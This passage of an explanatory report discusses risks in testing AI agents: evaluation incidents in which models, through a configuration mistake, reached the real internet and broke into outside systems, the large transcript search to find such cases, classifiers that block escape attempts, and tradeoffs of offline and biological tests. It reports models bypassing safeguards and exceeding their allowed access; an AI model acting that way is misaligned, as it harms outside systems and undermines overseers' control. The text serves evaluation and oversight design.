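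Finding these incidents afterwards also takes a lot of checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which models broke into outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because the search left out some transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which a first scan had found signs of internet access. Claude found no further cases as serious as the first four, though nobody could read enough of the transcripts to be sure.

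The suspension is to last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In its tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but the company already knew about those cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test. If it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

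Biological tests carry a different risk, because a successful agent might produce a dangerous design. Lee, Worland and colleagues limited this risk by working only on computers, using widely studied proteins, and withholding the viral sequences the agents generated. Testing complete workflows would give better evidence about the danger, but would also make such precautions more important.

Offline tests are safer but less realistic. Nearly half of the tools in the OpenTools experiments relied on outside services, so testers would have to imitate those services to test an agent offline with all the tools. A simple imitation of the university's analysis tool would probably not have included the flaw in its server, so the model's behaviour might never have been discovered. Testers could safely learn something about such behaviour by imitating the services an agent needs most, blocking everything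 else, and recording each attempt to get past the block.
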